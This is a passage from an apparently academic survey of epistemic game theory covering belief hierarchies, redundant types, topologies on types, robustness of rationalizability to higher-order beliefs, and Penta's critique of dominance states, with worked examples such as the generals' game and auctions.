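A player's belief hierarchy determines her ICR actions in any game. In practice, analysts observe choices and have to infer beliefs from them. An analyst who could put players into any game could tell any two hierarchies apart, provided she already knew what every outcome was worth to the players in every state. Without that knowledge, she could recover only a mixture of their beliefs and payoffs.

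### Redundant types

If types with the same hierarchy behave differently, choices can't identify types by their hierarchies. In the example by Ely and Pęski described earlier, the state is +1 or −1 and equals the product of the two players' types. A second type space, with one type per player, generates the same hierarchies. Ely and Pęski add a game in which each player chooses a, b or c, where c always gives a payoff of 0. In state +1, both players get 1 if they both choose a or both choose b. In state −1, both get 1 if one chooses a and the other b. In all other cases, a player who chose a or b gets −10.

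In the first type space, the players can coordinate perfectly. If type +1 chooses a and type −1 chooses b, the players choose the same action exactly when their types match, which happens when the state is +1. In the second type space, each player has only one type. If she must treat the other player's action as independent of the state, a and b each succeed with probability at most 1/2. She then expects at most 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 from either, so c is her only rationalizable action.

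Economists already knew that redundant types can help players coordinate, as a coin toss that both see would. Ely and Pęski point out that such a coin toss never changes which actions are rationalizable. The redundant types in their example do change this, because a player who learned the other's type would also learn the state.

Their remedy is to change what the beliefs are about. They ask what a player would think about the state if she learned the other player's type. In the first type space, she gives probability 1/2 to becoming certain of +1 and probability 1/2 to becoming certain of −1. In the second, she knows that she would still give each state probability 1/2. This distribution over her possible conditional beliefs is the first order of what Ely and Pęski call a *Δ-hierarchy*. The second order covers her conditional beliefs together with the other player's first-order belief, and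 so on. They prove that, in two-player games, two types have the same rationalizable actions in every game if and only if they have the same Δ-hierarchy. (Rationalizability here requires independence, unlike ICR.)

This also limits Brandenburger and Dekel's claim that we lose nothing by treating the universal type space as common knowledge among the players. The claim is true if we care only about beliefs. But if the players were sure that only universal types existed, and it were common knowledge that +1 and −1 are equally likely, they would have to choose c.

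In a 2009 article, Qingmin Liu interpreted redundant types as a sign that the modeller has left something out of Θ. Suppose that each player in the first type space sees a private coin marked + or −, and that the state is the product of the two signs. If Θ contains only the states +1 and −1, a player's two types have the same belief hierarchy. If we enlarge Θ to record the coins, a player who sees + is certain that her coin shows +, so her first-order belief differs from that of a player who sees −. If we then ignore the players' beliefs about the coins, we recover the old hierarchies. Liu showed that, under a mild technical condition, we can rewrite any type space with redundant types in this way.

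Whether types are redundant therefore depends on Θ. *When Do Types Induce the Same Belief Hierarchy?* (Perea and Kets, 2015) gives a way to check for redundancy without writing out any hierarchies. We start with each player's types in one group and separate those that give different probabilities to some event about the state. We then separate types that give different probabilities to some combination of states and groups of the other player's types, and repeat this step until the groups stop changing. Types that remain together have the same hierarchy.

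In Ely and Pęski's first type space, the types never separate, because every type gives each state probability 1/2. If Θ includes the coins, they separate in the first round. But in the e-mail game, all types from 1 onwards are certain that θ = 2/5, and each round after the first splits off only one of them, so separating type 100 from the types after it takes 101 rounds.

### Bets on beliefs, and bets on those bets

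ICR avoids the problem with redundant types because Dekel and colleagues proved that a player's ICR actions depend only on her hierarchy, so they can't reveal anything more. In Ely and Pęski's game, for example, all three actions are ICR in both type spaces. Conversely, Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006) proved in *Topologies on types* that if two types have different hierarchies, some game gives them different ICR actions.

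Their game asks players to report their beliefs and pays them by the same quadratic scoring rule that a planner can use to learn bidders' beliefs. Suppose there may be oil under a tract of land. A bidder who thinks the probability of oil is 0.6 would lose 2 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.18 on average by reporting 0.3 instead. If players can report any multiple of 0.1, her only rationalizable report is 0.6, and 0.3 is the only one for a bidder who thinks the probability is 0.3.

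This bet can't separate two bidders who differ only in what they think about their rival. Suppose that Ann and Beth both give oil probability 0.6. Beth is certain that her rival does too. Ann thinks that her rival has seen a geological survey, and her second-order belief is the one in the earlier table:

| | Rival gives oil 0.9 | Rival gives oil 0.6 | Rival gives oil 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: oil | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
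| Ann: no oil | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Beth: oil | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Beth: no oil | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

To separate them, the game also pays each player for a second report, a joint distribution over the state and the rival's first report. The rival's best first report is her honest one, whatever anyone else does, so after one round of deletion a bet on her report is a bet on her belief. If Ann made Beth's second report, she would lose 0.88, the sum of the squared differences between their beliefs. A third report is a bet on the rival's first two reports, and so on.

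Dekel and colleagues allow only finitely many possible reports at each order, so a player whose belief falls between two of them picks the nearest. A game with finitely many reports cannot reveal a whole hierarchy, but any two different hierarchies differ at some finite order, and a game with enough reports and a fine enough grid separates them.

The theorem also relies on richness in the games that the analyst can offer. Dekel and colleagues assume that she can attach any payoffs to any state, much as Savage assumed in the theory of individual choice. This is reasonable when the state concerns oil, since she can pay people according to what the drill finds. It is harder to accept if a state of nature fully describes the players' payoffs, because changing the payoffs then means changing the state. Dekel and colleagues acknowledge this conflict with the usual interpretation of the universal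 type space.

### When money is worth more in some states

The scoring rule reveals Ann's belief only if a payment is worth the same to her whether or not there is oil. Suppose Clara gives oil probability 0.5, but money is worth 1.5 times as much to her if there is oil, because she would need cash for drilling equipment. When she evaluates a bet, she gives payments in the oil state a weight of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and other payments a weight of 0.5. These weights are in the ratio 3 to 2, as are Ann's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Clara therefore ranks all bets on oil as Ann does, and under the scoring rule she reports 0.6.

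Many other bidders would make the same choices. If u(oil) and u(no oil) are the values of an extra dollar in the two states, a bidder who gives oil probability p behaves like Ann whenever

**u(oil) / u(no oil) = 1.5 × (1 − p) / p**

For every p strictly between 0 and 1, some ratio satisfies this equation. Someone who thinks oil has probability 0.9 would also report 0.6 if money were worth a sixth as much to her when there is oil as when there is none.

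The same difficulty arises when one person's preferences depend on another person. Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi (2011) observe in *Interdependent Preferences and Strategic Distinguishability* that economists assume such dependence for informational or psychological reasons. A collector might want a painting more when her rival wants it, either because the rival is an expert or because she enjoys owning what other people want, and her bids could be the same in both cases.

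Two types are *strategically distinguishable* if they must choose different actions in some game. The published article, *Interdependent preferences and strategic distinguishability* (2017), proves that two types are distinguishable if and only if they have different hierarchies of preferences. This holds for equilibrium, for rationalizability and for the solution concepts in between.

Ganguli and Heifetz (2012) describe such a hierarchy in *Universal interactive preferences*. The first level is a player's ranking of fixed outcomes. The second is her ranking of *acts*, which are plans whose outcome depends on the state and on how the other players rank fixed outcomes. At the third level, the outcome can also depend on the others' second-level rankings. They prove that a universal space of these hierarchies exists under weak conditions, even for some preferences that no single probability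 distribution can represent. If a player maximizes expected utility, her ranking depends on her probabilities multiplied by her utilities, so Ann and Clara rank the bets identically.

Rich payoffs therefore make beliefs harder to infer from choices. The art collectors H and H' both value the painting at 2. If the analyst knows that money is always worth the same to them, a scoring rule separates them, because H reports that her rival has value 2 with probability 0.8 and H' reports 0.2. If the analyst has to allow for payoff types like Clara's, each report fits many combinations of payoffs and beliefs. Even in the first case, the analyst can't predict a collector's report from her value alone. The analyst infers her belief by holding payoffs fixed and observing her report.

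### Types that behave alike

Even an analyst who knows the payoffs learns only ten orders of belief from a game with ten reports. How much the remaining orders matter depends on which hierarchies we regard as close. In the product topology, the e-mail types approach common knowledge that θ = 2/5, yet they never behave as a general with common knowledge could. In 2006, Dekel and colleagues proposed a *strategic topology*, in which types are close only if they behave similarly in games.

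To measure similarity, they call an action *ε-rationalizable* if it survives the rounds of deletion when players can accept an expected payoff up to ε below the best available. If θ = 2/5 is common knowledge, a general can attack with ε = 0. In the e-mail game with the state −2/5, each type from 1 onwards assigns probability 2/3 to facing a general who holds back. She expects at most (2/3) × (−3/5) + (1/3) × (2/5) = −4/15 from attacking, so she attacks only if ε is at least 4/15. A sequence of types converges in the strategic topology only if, for every action in every game, the smallest ε that makes the action ε-rationalizable converges to its value for the limit type. For attacking, this ε never falls below 4/15 along the e-mail types but is 0 under common knowledge, so the e-mail types don't converge to common knowledge.

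This undermines the claim that almost every type has a single ICR action. When θ = 2/5 is common knowledge, a general who expects the other to attack gains 2/5 by attacking, and one who expects the other to hold back avoids losing 3/5 by holding back. Each action is strictly better under the corresponding belief, so both remain ICR actions for every type close enough in the strategic topology. The types with several ICR actions therefore include an open set and no longer lie only on boundaries.

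The two topologies also differ in whether types from common-prior models can approximate every finite type. In the product topology, such types come arbitrarily close to every finite type, a fact Weinstein and Yildiz relied on. Dekel and colleagues show that this fails in the strategic topology. They use a trade in which one person gains 1 and the other loses 2, with the state determining who gains. Anyone who refuses gets 0, and anyone who agrees alone loses 2. If it is common knowledge that each is certain the state favours her, both can agree to trade.

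With a common prior, the trade isn't even 1/4-rationalizable. Anyone who agreed would need p − 2(1 − p) ≥ −1/4, and so p ≥ 7/12, where p is the probability that the state favours her and the other person also agrees. No single prior can make each of two opposite states that likely on average.

Finite models do better by this standard. Dekel and colleagues prove that every type has finite types arbitrarily close to it in the strategic topology. They choose a finite list of games that approximates all games with a given number of actions. For each type, they record the smallest ε for each action in each game on the list. Rounding these numbers leaves only finitely many different records, and each record becomes a type in a finite model. But the resulting types can be very complicated, and Dekel and colleagues warn that the theorem doesn't justify using any particular simple model.

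They also assume a limit on the size of payoffs. Without one, some game would magnify even the smallest difference in beliefs, so no two different types would be close. Crémer and McLean's bets need payments without a fixed limit, so Dekel and colleagues doubt that their topology can help settle the dispute about full surplus extraction.

### Types that are close at every order

The strategic topology defines closeness through behaviour, so it doesn't identify which beliefs produce similar behaviour. *Uniform topologies on types* (Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues, 2010) defines closeness through beliefs instead. It measures the distance between two types at each order and takes the supremum of these distances. Two types are close in this *uniform-weak topology* only if their beliefs are similar at all orders at once.

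When the limit is common certainty of a state, convergence in the uniform-weak topology is equivalent to an older idea, *common p-belief*. A player has common p-belief in θ = 2/5 if she gives it probability at least p, gives probability at least p to the event that it is true and the others give it probability at least p, and so on without end. Type 0 in the e-mail game gives θ = 2/5 a probability of only 1/3. If p is above 1/3, type 0 therefore lacks common p-belief, and so does type 1, who gives probability 2/3 to facing type 0. Type 2 then lacks it because of type 1, and so on through all the types. In the uniform-weak topology, each type is at a distance of 2/3 from common certainty, however many messages get through.

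A different kind of doubt still leaves both actions ICR. Suppose each general gives probability 0.99 to θ = 2/5 and the other sharing this belief, and probability 0.01 to θ = −2/5 and the other being in a situation where −2/5 is common knowledge. If generals who share the belief attack, each expects 0.99 × 2/5 − 0.01 × 7/5 = 0.382 from attacking. Holding back is also a best response if the other general holds back.

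Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two types are within δ of each other at every order, then in every game with payoffs between −M and M, any action that is ICR for one type is 4Mδ-rationalizable for the other. They also prove a converse for finite types, showing that any sequence that converges to a finite type in the strategic topology also converges in the uniform-weak topology. So for the models economists usually write down, behaving alike in games amounts to having similar beliefs at every order.

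The proof of the converse needs a cleverer game than the earlier one with reports, where separating types takes more actions as the order rises and the loss from imitating another type shrinks towards zero. Chen and colleagues instead let players report entire types from a finite model, and penalize them if the other player's report is outside the model. Types in the model can rationalizably report themselves, but no type can rationalizably report another that is far enough from it at some order, however high, because the need to coordinate makes errors at very high orders affect every lower order.

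Finite models look less adequate if the approximation has to work in all games at once. Chen and colleagues show that the finite types are then *nowhere dense*, meaning that every open set contains a smaller open set with no finite types. In their version of the e-mail game, every finite type is at a uniform-weak distance of at least 1/3 from each e-mail type. An economist studying a given game can still find a finite model that gives nearly the right behaviour, but a mechanism designer, who has not yet chosen the game, may not have one that works for every candidate game.

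Even closeness at every order depends on how we measure it. Suppose a general has the 1 percent doubt described above, and we calculate her expectation of the other's expectation of her expectation, and so on, of the probability of θ = 2/5. With 500 nested expectations, the result is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, compared with 1 under common certainty. She is therefore far from common certainty in a topology based on these nested expectations. In the uniform-weak topology, her distance from it is 0.01, which fits her behaviour in the generals' game much better.

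### Which types are fragile

In 2011 Ely and Pęski defined a type as *critical* if, in some game, an action is strictly rationalizable for it but not for types arbitrarily close to it in the product topology. Chen and colleagues summarize their result as saying that a type is critical exactly when, for some p above zero, it has common p-belief in a closed proper subset of the universal type space.

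Every finite type meets this condition. In the model with L and H, each collector is certain that her rival is L or H, certain that her rival is certain of the same about her, and so on. Almost all types in models with a common prior meet it too. Yet the types that are not critical form a residual set in the product topology, so by that standard most types are not fragile. Economists work almost entirely with critical types, because a useful model has to assume that the players agree about something.

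The product topology is therefore a poor test for choosing between models. Every finite model fails it in some game, whether its assumptions about beliefs are sensible or absurd. The uniform-weak topology is more discriminating, because under it the generals' 1 percent doubt is a small change and the e-mail game is a large one.

Weinstein and Yildiz reply that an analyst learns only a few orders of belief, and those imprecisely. The reporting game supports this view, because an analyst who runs it learns the first k orders to within the grid spacing, which is what closeness in the product topology requires. She has no comparable way to measure a uniform-weak distance.

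An analyst may still have indirect evidence about the higher orders if she knows how the players formed their beliefs. *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians* (Liang, 2020) gives the example of two governors who each choose a strong or a weak lockdown during an epidemic. A strong lockdown lowers a governor's payoff by 1 and stops the disease only if both choose it. Otherwise each governor also loses β, the growth rate of the disease. The governors estimate β from the same case counts, and it is common knowledge that both are certain β lies within a confidence interval around the estimate. Their beliefs may differ, but the interval limits how much they differ at every order.

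If the true β is above 1, a strong lockdown is rationalizable when β is common knowledge. Liang shows that the analyst can be more confident that a strong lockdown is rationalizable for the governors when they see more data, and less confident when the data are noisier. The argument requires that all the statistical methods the governors might use converge at a common rate. If there are too many such methods, some may still give very different answers however much data the governors see, and the analyst's confidence need not improve.

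## 2012–2022: Objections to dominance states in static games

The generals can easily imagine a state in which Attack is dominant, because the enemy might be very weak. In other games, payoff richness requires dominance states that are much less plausible. Weinstein and Yildiz rely on such states for their structure theorem, which shows that a small change in beliefs can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. Penta objects that in an auction the assumption requires states in which even absurd bids are dominant.

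### Bids that nobody would want to make

Suppose two collectors bid for a painting, the higher bidder wins and pays her own bid, and neither could value the painting at more than 2. A winning bid of 3 then always loses money. Payoff richness still requires a state in which 3 is a collector's best bid whatever her rival does. If the rival bids 0, a bid of 2.9 also wins, so the collector must prefer paying 3 to paying 2.9. Raising her value for the painting wouldn't create this preference, since she gets the painting either way.

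Even a sensible bid can't be strictly dominant for a collector who cares only about whether she wins and what she pays. If her rival bids 5, bids of 1 and 1.5 both lose and cost her nothing, so neither is better. For a bid to be strictly dominant, she would have to care about the number she writes down for its own sake, or misunderstand the rules.

Penta concludes that payoff richness means no longer assuming common knowledge that bidders are rational, know the rules, and prefer to pay less. An economist may care whether a prediction survives small doubts about the painting's value, but not whether it survives doubts about these assumptions.

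Economists often regard dominance states as artificial states that a modeller adds to represent a lack of common knowledge. Penta compares them to the *commitment types* in models of reputation, which choose one action whatever they expect others to do. In the standard example, a chain store would lose money by fighting a new competitor, but it may fight anyway if competitors suspect it is the type that always fights. Models of financial markets use "noise traders" in a similar way. Economists who accept these types have little reason to reject dominance states just because they are artificial.

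In a reputation model, however, the competitors themselves give the commitment type some probability, whereas only A₀, at the bottom of the ladder of types from the generals' game, gives the state 6/5 any probability. The generals higher up needn't think that anyone has a dominant action, which makes the assumption easier to accept. It is also harder to test, because that state doesn't appear in the first 100 orders of A₁₀₀'s beliefs.

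### Unique best replies in place of dominance

Penta's 2013 article lets the modeller keep any restriction on payoffs and asks how much of the structure theorem remains. It starts from the actions that are dominant somewhere and adds others in steps:

- A⁰_i contains the actions of player i that are strictly dominant in some state in Θ.
- A¹_i contains the actions that are player i's unique best reply to some belief about the state and the others' actions, provided that the others use only actions in A⁰.
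- A²_i allows the others to use any action in A¹, and so on.

Writing BR_i(β) for the set of player i's best replies to a belief β, the general step is:

**Aᵏ_i = {a_i : BR_i(β) = {a_i} for some β in Δ(Θ × Aᵏ⁻¹_{−i})}**

Each set contains the one before it. If there are finitely many actions, the sets stop growing after finitely many steps, and A^∞_i is the final set. Payoff richness is the special case in which A⁰ contains every action.

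Suppose an ICR action of a finite type t belongs to A^∞, and t can justify it by expecting the others to use only actions in A^∞. By Penta's theorem, it is then the only ICR action of some types arbitrarily close to t. An *Erratum* to the article tightens the second condition by requiring that the action t expects from each opposing type also be one that the opposing type can justify in the same way.

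The proof changes Weinstein and Yildiz's argument in two places. Their ladders start from types that are certain of a dominance state, but Penta must first build other starting types. Suppose an action a is the unique best reply to a belief that the other player chooses b with probability 0.7 and c with probability 0.3, where b and c are each dominant in some state. The starting type for a assigns probability 0.7 to the other player being certain of b's dominance state and 0.3 to the other player being certain of c's. Its only ICR action is a. The same method gives starting types for the actions in A², then A³, and so on.

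Penta's second change is to how ties are broken. There may be no dominance state to break a tie in favour of a, so he mixes in a small amount of the starting type's belief instead. The rest of the ladder is unchanged.

### The public-good game

Penta shows how far this can go with a game between two residents who must settle on the size of a public project. Each proposes 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, and the authority carries out the average of the two proposals. The best size for both is θ, which takes one of the same five values, and each resident's payoff is

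**u_i = −(θ − (a₁ + a₂)/2)²**

A resident maximizes her expected payoff by proposing 2E[θ] − E[a_j], or the nearest available proposal, where E[θ] is her expectation of the best size and E[a_j] is her expectation of the other resident's proposal. If θ = 0, this value is at most 0, so proposing 0 is dominant. If θ = 1, it is at least 1, so proposing 1 is dominant. The three middle proposals aren't dominant in any of the five states.

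A proposal of 1/4 would not be dominant even if we allowed the residents other tastes about the project's size. To be dominant, it must beat 1/2 when the other resident proposes 0, so the resident must prefer a project of 1/8 to one of 1/4. It must also beat 0 when the other resident proposes 1/4, which requires the opposite preference. Payoff richness therefore fails for anyone who knows the rules and cares only about the result.

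Now suppose a resident is certain that θ = 1/2. Her best proposal is 1 minus the proposal she expects from the other resident, who may propose only 0 or 1:

| Probability that the other proposes 1 | Probability that the other proposes 0 | Unique best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

So A⁰ contains only 0 and 1, but A¹ contains all five proposals, and the theorem applies to every one of them. If θ = 1/2 is common knowledge, all five are ICR actions. The obvious prediction is that both residents propose 1/2. To build a resident with nearly the same beliefs who has to propose 1/4, we can proceed as follows:

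1. A resident who is certain that θ = 0 proposes 0, and one who is certain that θ = 1 proposes 1.
2. A resident who is certain that θ = 1/2 and that she faces someone who will propose 0 has to propose 1. If she is certain that she faces someone who will propose 1, she has to propose 0.
3. We repeat step 2 as often as we like, each time letting the new residents face those from the previous round. After k rounds, we have one resident who must propose 0 and another who must propose 1, and the first k orders of belief of both are the same as under common knowledge of θ = 1/2.
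4. The last resident is certain that θ = 1/2. She gives probability 3/4 to facing the one who proposes 1 and 1/4 to facing the one who proposes 0, so she proposes 1/4.

If θ = 1/4 is common knowledge, the ICR proposals are 0, 1/4 and 1/2, and we can again make any one of them the only ICR proposal by changing beliefs slightly. The prediction that both residents propose the best size is robust only when that size is 0 or 1.

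These residents are uncertain only about θ, not about the rules or whether both of them want a project of size θ. The original model already included every value of θ. The objection to artificial states is therefore not a defense of the obvious equilibrium in this game.

### Auctions with milder commitment

The objection has more force in auctions. Penta considers a second-price auction in which each bidder privately knows a number t_i and the object is worth t₁ + t₂ to both. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each bids twice her number. There are also many asymmetric equilibria, including one in which bidder 1 bids 5 times her number and bidder 2 bids 1.25 times hers. If t₁ = 0.4 and t₂ = 0.8, bidder 2 wins and pays 0.8 in the symmetric equilibrium, but bidder 1 wins and pays 1 in this asymmetric one.

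An economist might want to predict the symmetric equilibrium. Penta allows dominance states only for bids that some type makes in some equilibrium, which excludes absurd bids. The theorem still makes each type's equilibrium bids, including those from asymmetric equilibria, uniquely rationalizable for nearby types. The same argument works for any equilibrium concept, as long as there is a dominance state for each action that the concept allows. Players need only consider it possible, at some high order, that someone has committed herself to an equilibrium bid.

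This is a much smaller departure from the original auction than payoff richness, but the dominance states are still artificial. In a second-price auction, too, any two bids below the rival's lose, so no bid is strictly dominant for a bidder who cares only about whether they win and what they pay.

A similar problem arises in mechanism design, where the actions are messages that the planner invents. Marion Oury and Olivier Tercieux applied Weinstein and Yildiz's results there in 2012 by adding states in which the messages themselves affect payoffs. Penta suggests that the 2013 theorem could improve on this, because it lets the planner keep the assumption that messages affect payoffs only through outcomes.

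### How few dominance states are enough

In the public-good game, two dominance states and one state in the middle were enough to reach every action. Penta generalizes this. Each player must have two actions, a first and a second, each dominant in some state. There must also be one state in which every action of every player is the unique best reply to some mixture of two profiles, one where all the others play their first action and one where they all play their second. A^∞ then contains every action, so both the structure theorem and generic uniqueness hold without payoff richness.

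This brings the theorem closer to global games, which usually need dominance states only for the highest and lowest actions. But global games assume common knowledge that actions are *strategic complements*, meaning that a player gains more from raising her action when others raise theirs. Penta needs complementarity in only one state, which the players may think very unlikely. In that state, no action can be dominated, and the gains from raising one's own action must diminish in a suitable way.

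Penta's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Chen, Takahashi and Xiong (2022), in *Robust refinement of rationalizability with arbitrary payoff uncertainty*, found conditions that are both. Wang, who extends their method to games with several stages, puts the conditions into words. For a static game in which players have no private information about payoffs, they are:

- The structure theorem holds if and only if every action that is rationalizable for some type is the only rationalizable action of some type.
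- Generic uniqueness holds if and only if every type has at least one rationalizable action that is the only rationalizable action of some type.

The second type can be anywhere in the universal type space, even far from the first. Wang notes that checking the conditions requires solving only finite-dimensional optimization problems, even though the space is infinite-dimensional.

The generals' game shows how the two conditions can come apart:

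| States in Θ | Actions that are unique for some type | Structure theorem | Generic uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | None | Fails | Fails |
| 2/5 and 6/5 | Attack | Fails | Holds |
| −2/5 and 2/5 | No Attack | Fails | Holds |
| −2/5, 2/5 and 6/5 | Both | Holds | Holds |

In the second row, a general who expects the other to attack gains at least 2/5 by attacking, whatever the state. Attack is therefore rationalizable for every type, and for almost every type it is the only rationalizable action. No change in beliefs can make No Attack the only rationalizable action.

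When the only states are 2/5 and 6/5, a refinement that always selects Attack is robust, contrary to Weinstein and Yildiz's conclusion for rich payoffs. Chen and colleagues call a refinement robust if it comes from an *upper hemicontinuous* prediction rule, meaning that any action the rule predicts for types arbitrarily close to a type t is also predicted for t. In Wang's version of their test for finite types, the prediction for t must include at least one action from each set of rationalizable actions that occurs arbitrarily close to t. With these two states, every such set contains Attack. If we add the state −2/5, holding back is the only rationalizable action for some types near common knowledge of 2/5, so the prediction for common knowledge of 2/5 must include both actions.

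The argument that different kinds of noise can select different actions therefore depends on which states the modeller allows. It applies to a global game in which θ can be below 0 or above 1, but not to the first version of the e-mail game if −2/5 and 2/5 are the only possible states, because then only No Attack can be selected. Chen and colleagues also use their conditions to find robust refinements for first-price auctions and for markets in which firms choose quantities.

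### Selections that survive errors in payoffs

Some selections depend on very small payoff differences. At θ = 0, for example, we broke the tie in favour of Attack by a margin of only 0.012. If the analyst has overestimated the payoff from attacking by 0.02, the general should hold back.

*Weak Selection versus Strong Selection of Rationalizability via Perturbations of Higher-order Beliefs* (Chen and Xiong, 2011) distinguishes such cases from the e-mail game. An action is *weakly selected* for type t if it is the only rationalizable action for a sequence of types converging to t. It is *strongly selected* if, for some fixed ε > 0, it is the only ε-rationalizable action along the sequence. In the e-mail game with −2/5, every type from 1 onwards loses at least 4/15 by attacking, so No Attack is strongly selected. At θ = 0, attacking can only be weakly selected.

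Chen, Takahashi and Xiong (2014), in *The robust selection of rationalizability*, develop this into a notion of selection that must survive errors in payoffs. They find that among types with several rationalizable actions, "almost all" selections are fragile. Chen and Xiong explain why in a working paper. Suppose a general is certain that θ = 2/5 and gives probability 0.6 to a rival whose only rationalizable action is Attack and 0.4 to one whose only rationalizable action is No Attack. She knows how each possible rival will behave, so both actions are rationalizable for her only because their expected payoffs are exactly equal. A small change in her beliefs can break the tie, but only by a small margin. Among types with several rationalizable actions, those who, like her, are certain that their opponents have unique rationalizable actions form a residual set.

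Common knowledge that θ = 2/5 is one of the exceptions. Each action is then strictly better for a general who expects the other general to choose it, and the 2014 article shows that any such *strictly rationalizable* action can be robustly selected. Economists' standard examples of multiple equilibria usually have strict incentives too, so requiring robustness to payoff errors doesn't support a refinement that selects one equilibrium over another.

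Strictness isn't necessary, though. In an example from the working paper, player 1 chooses a or b and player 2 chooses c, d or e. In the main state, both get 1 from the pairs (a, c), (b, d) and (b, e), and 0 from the others. Player 2 can never strictly prefer d to e there, so b is not strictly rationalizable. Suppose d is dominant for player 2 in another state. A player 1 who is certain of the main state and certain that player 2 believes in the other one has to choose b. A player 2 who expects this may choose d or e, and b is the best reply to both. The ladder can therefore continue indefinitely and strongly select b, even though it doesn't determine whether player 2 chooses d or e.

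To capture such cases, Chen and colleagues track sets of actions. In the example, {b} leads to {d, e}, which leads back to {b}. They call a family of such sets a *curb collection*. For each set in the family, there is a belief about which of the other players' sets will apply, and the set contains every best reply to that belief, whatever the others do within those sets. In games of complete information, an action can be strongly selected exactly when it is the only member of some set in a curb collection.

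Strict incentives also matter if we consider only types who are almost certain of the payoffs, almost certain that the others are, and so on at every order. Morris, Takahashi and Tercieux ask in *Robust rationalizability under almost common certainty of payoffs* which actions remain rationalizable for all such types. Every strictly rationalizable action does, but a weakly dominant one may not. It can tie with another action against the opponent's expected choice, and a slight doubt about payoffs may then make the other action better.

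### Players who stop reasoning

So far, it has been common knowledge that every player has beliefs at all orders. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, drop this assumption but keep rich payoffs. They cite experiments suggesting that people often reason through only a few orders. A player of *depth* k has beliefs only up to order k. A player of depth 1 has a belief about the state but none about her opponent's beliefs, so she can expect any behaviour from the opponent when justifying an action.

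Heifetz and Kets use the generals' payoffs with two states, θ = 2 and θ = −1. Attack is dominant in the first and No Attack in the second. A general who thinks the states are equally likely expects θ to be 1/2, so she should attack if she thinks the other will attack with probability above 1/2. The argument then goes up one depth at a time:

1. A general of depth 1 with this belief can justify either action, because she can expect anything of the other. This remains true if her probability for θ = 2 is anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3.
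2. A general of depth 2 has the same belief about the state and is certain that she faces such a general of depth 1. That general may do either, so she can justify either action too.
3. The same holds for depth 3, depth 4 and every other finite depth.
4. A general who can reason without limit, but is certain that the other has one of these finite depths, can also justify both actions. So can a general who is certain that she faces a general like that, and so on.

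At each step, small changes in beliefs leave both actions rationalizable. We can continue until all the generals reason without limit, are certain that the others do, are certain that the others are certain of this, and so on up to any finite order. Heifetz and Kets call this *almost-common belief* in infinite depth.

Weinstein and Yildiz's ladder fails here because it changes beliefs at very high orders. A general of depth 100 has no belief of order 101 to change. A general with unlimited depth may be unsure where the other's reasoning stops, but the probability that it continues beyond order k goes to zero as k grows. Changes at sufficiently high orders therefore affect her expected payoffs by less than the margin by which each action is a best reply.

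The result needs its own richness condition, which requires that, for some belief about the state, each of several actions is a strict best reply to some behaviour of the opponent. Global games satisfy both this condition and payoff richness. A complete-information game with two strict equilibria satisfies this condition but not payoff richness. If each player earns 1 for matching her action to the state, which has two possible values, payoff richness holds but this condition fails, because the opponent's behaviour never matters.

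In the standard global game, a general with a signal of 0.4 has to hold back. If the noise in each signal is uniform between −ε and ε, the generals' signals differ by at most 2ε, so each round of deletion extends the range of signals that require holding back by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.001, it takes at least 200 rounds to extend that range from 0 to 0.4. A general who reasons through only 100 rounds can still justify attacking at 0.4. Heifetz and Kets prove that for any given number of orders of belief in unlimited reasoning, both actions become robustly rationalizable at every signal between 0 and 1 as the noise vanishes.

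They also show that every strict equilibrium is robust in some models of this kind. Suppose θ = 0.4 is common knowledge. If we assume that all generals of depth 1 attack, then attacking is strictly best at depth 2, and likewise at every greater depth. If we assume that they hold back, everyone else does too. Either equilibrium can therefore be robust, so an economist needs a further criterion, such as payoff dominance, to choose between them.

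How much this helps an analyst depends on what she can observe. Heifetz and Kets treat a type whose beliefs stop at order 100 as far from one whose beliefs continue, even if their first 100 orders agree, because an analyst who looked for beliefs at order 101 could tell them apart. But if the limits on reasoning appear only at order 200 of the generals' beliefs about each other, an analyst who knows only the first 100 orders can't tell whether there are any limits, so she can't rule out either Heifetz and Kets's types, who robustly have two actions, or Weinstein and Yildiz's, who have one.

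### Fading confidence in rationality

*Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information* (Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin, 2020) models players who have beliefs at every order but are not certain that others are rational. For each n = 1, 2, 3, …, λ_n is the probability they attach to (n − 1)th-order belief in rationality. ICR is the case in which every λ_n is 1.

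Suppose first that the probability is 0.9 at every order. On the ladder that starts from θ = 6/5, A₁ thinks A₀ will attack with probability at least 0.9. She needs only 0.6, so she attacks. The next general reasons the same way and also expects an attack with probability at least 0.9. The doubts don't accumulate along the ladder, because each general still has only one rational choice. On the ladder that starts from θ = −2/5, confidence above 0.4 is enough for every general to hold back. With any constant confidence above 0.6, small changes in beliefs can therefore still select either action.

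Now suppose that confidence falls to 0.3 by order 50. A general on the hundredth rung of the first ladder assigns probability at most 0.3 to the other general having followed the reasoning up from the bottom. Otherwise the other general might do anything, so she can justify any probability of attack between 0.3 and 1. Both actions remain open to her, as they do when θ = 2/5 is common knowledge.

Germano and colleagues prove in general that Weinstein and Yildiz's discontinuity remains if λ_n stays above a suitable threshold at every order, and disappears if λ_n converges to zero. The structure theorem's conclusion can therefore fail even when a player is almost certain that her opponent is rational, and almost certain of the next few orders, if her confidence converges to zero at higher orders.

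## 2012–2026: Richness in dynamic games

Payoff richness requires implausible states in a sealed-bid auction, and no set of states can satisfy it in most multi-stage games. Suppose a rival firm decides whether to open a shop next to a chain store. If the rival stays out, the game ends. If it enters, the chain store either starts a price war or shares the market.

| Outcome | Rival's payoff | Chain store's payoff |
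|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 3 |
| Rival enters, chain store fights | −1 | 0 |
| Rival enters, chain store shares | 1 | 1 |

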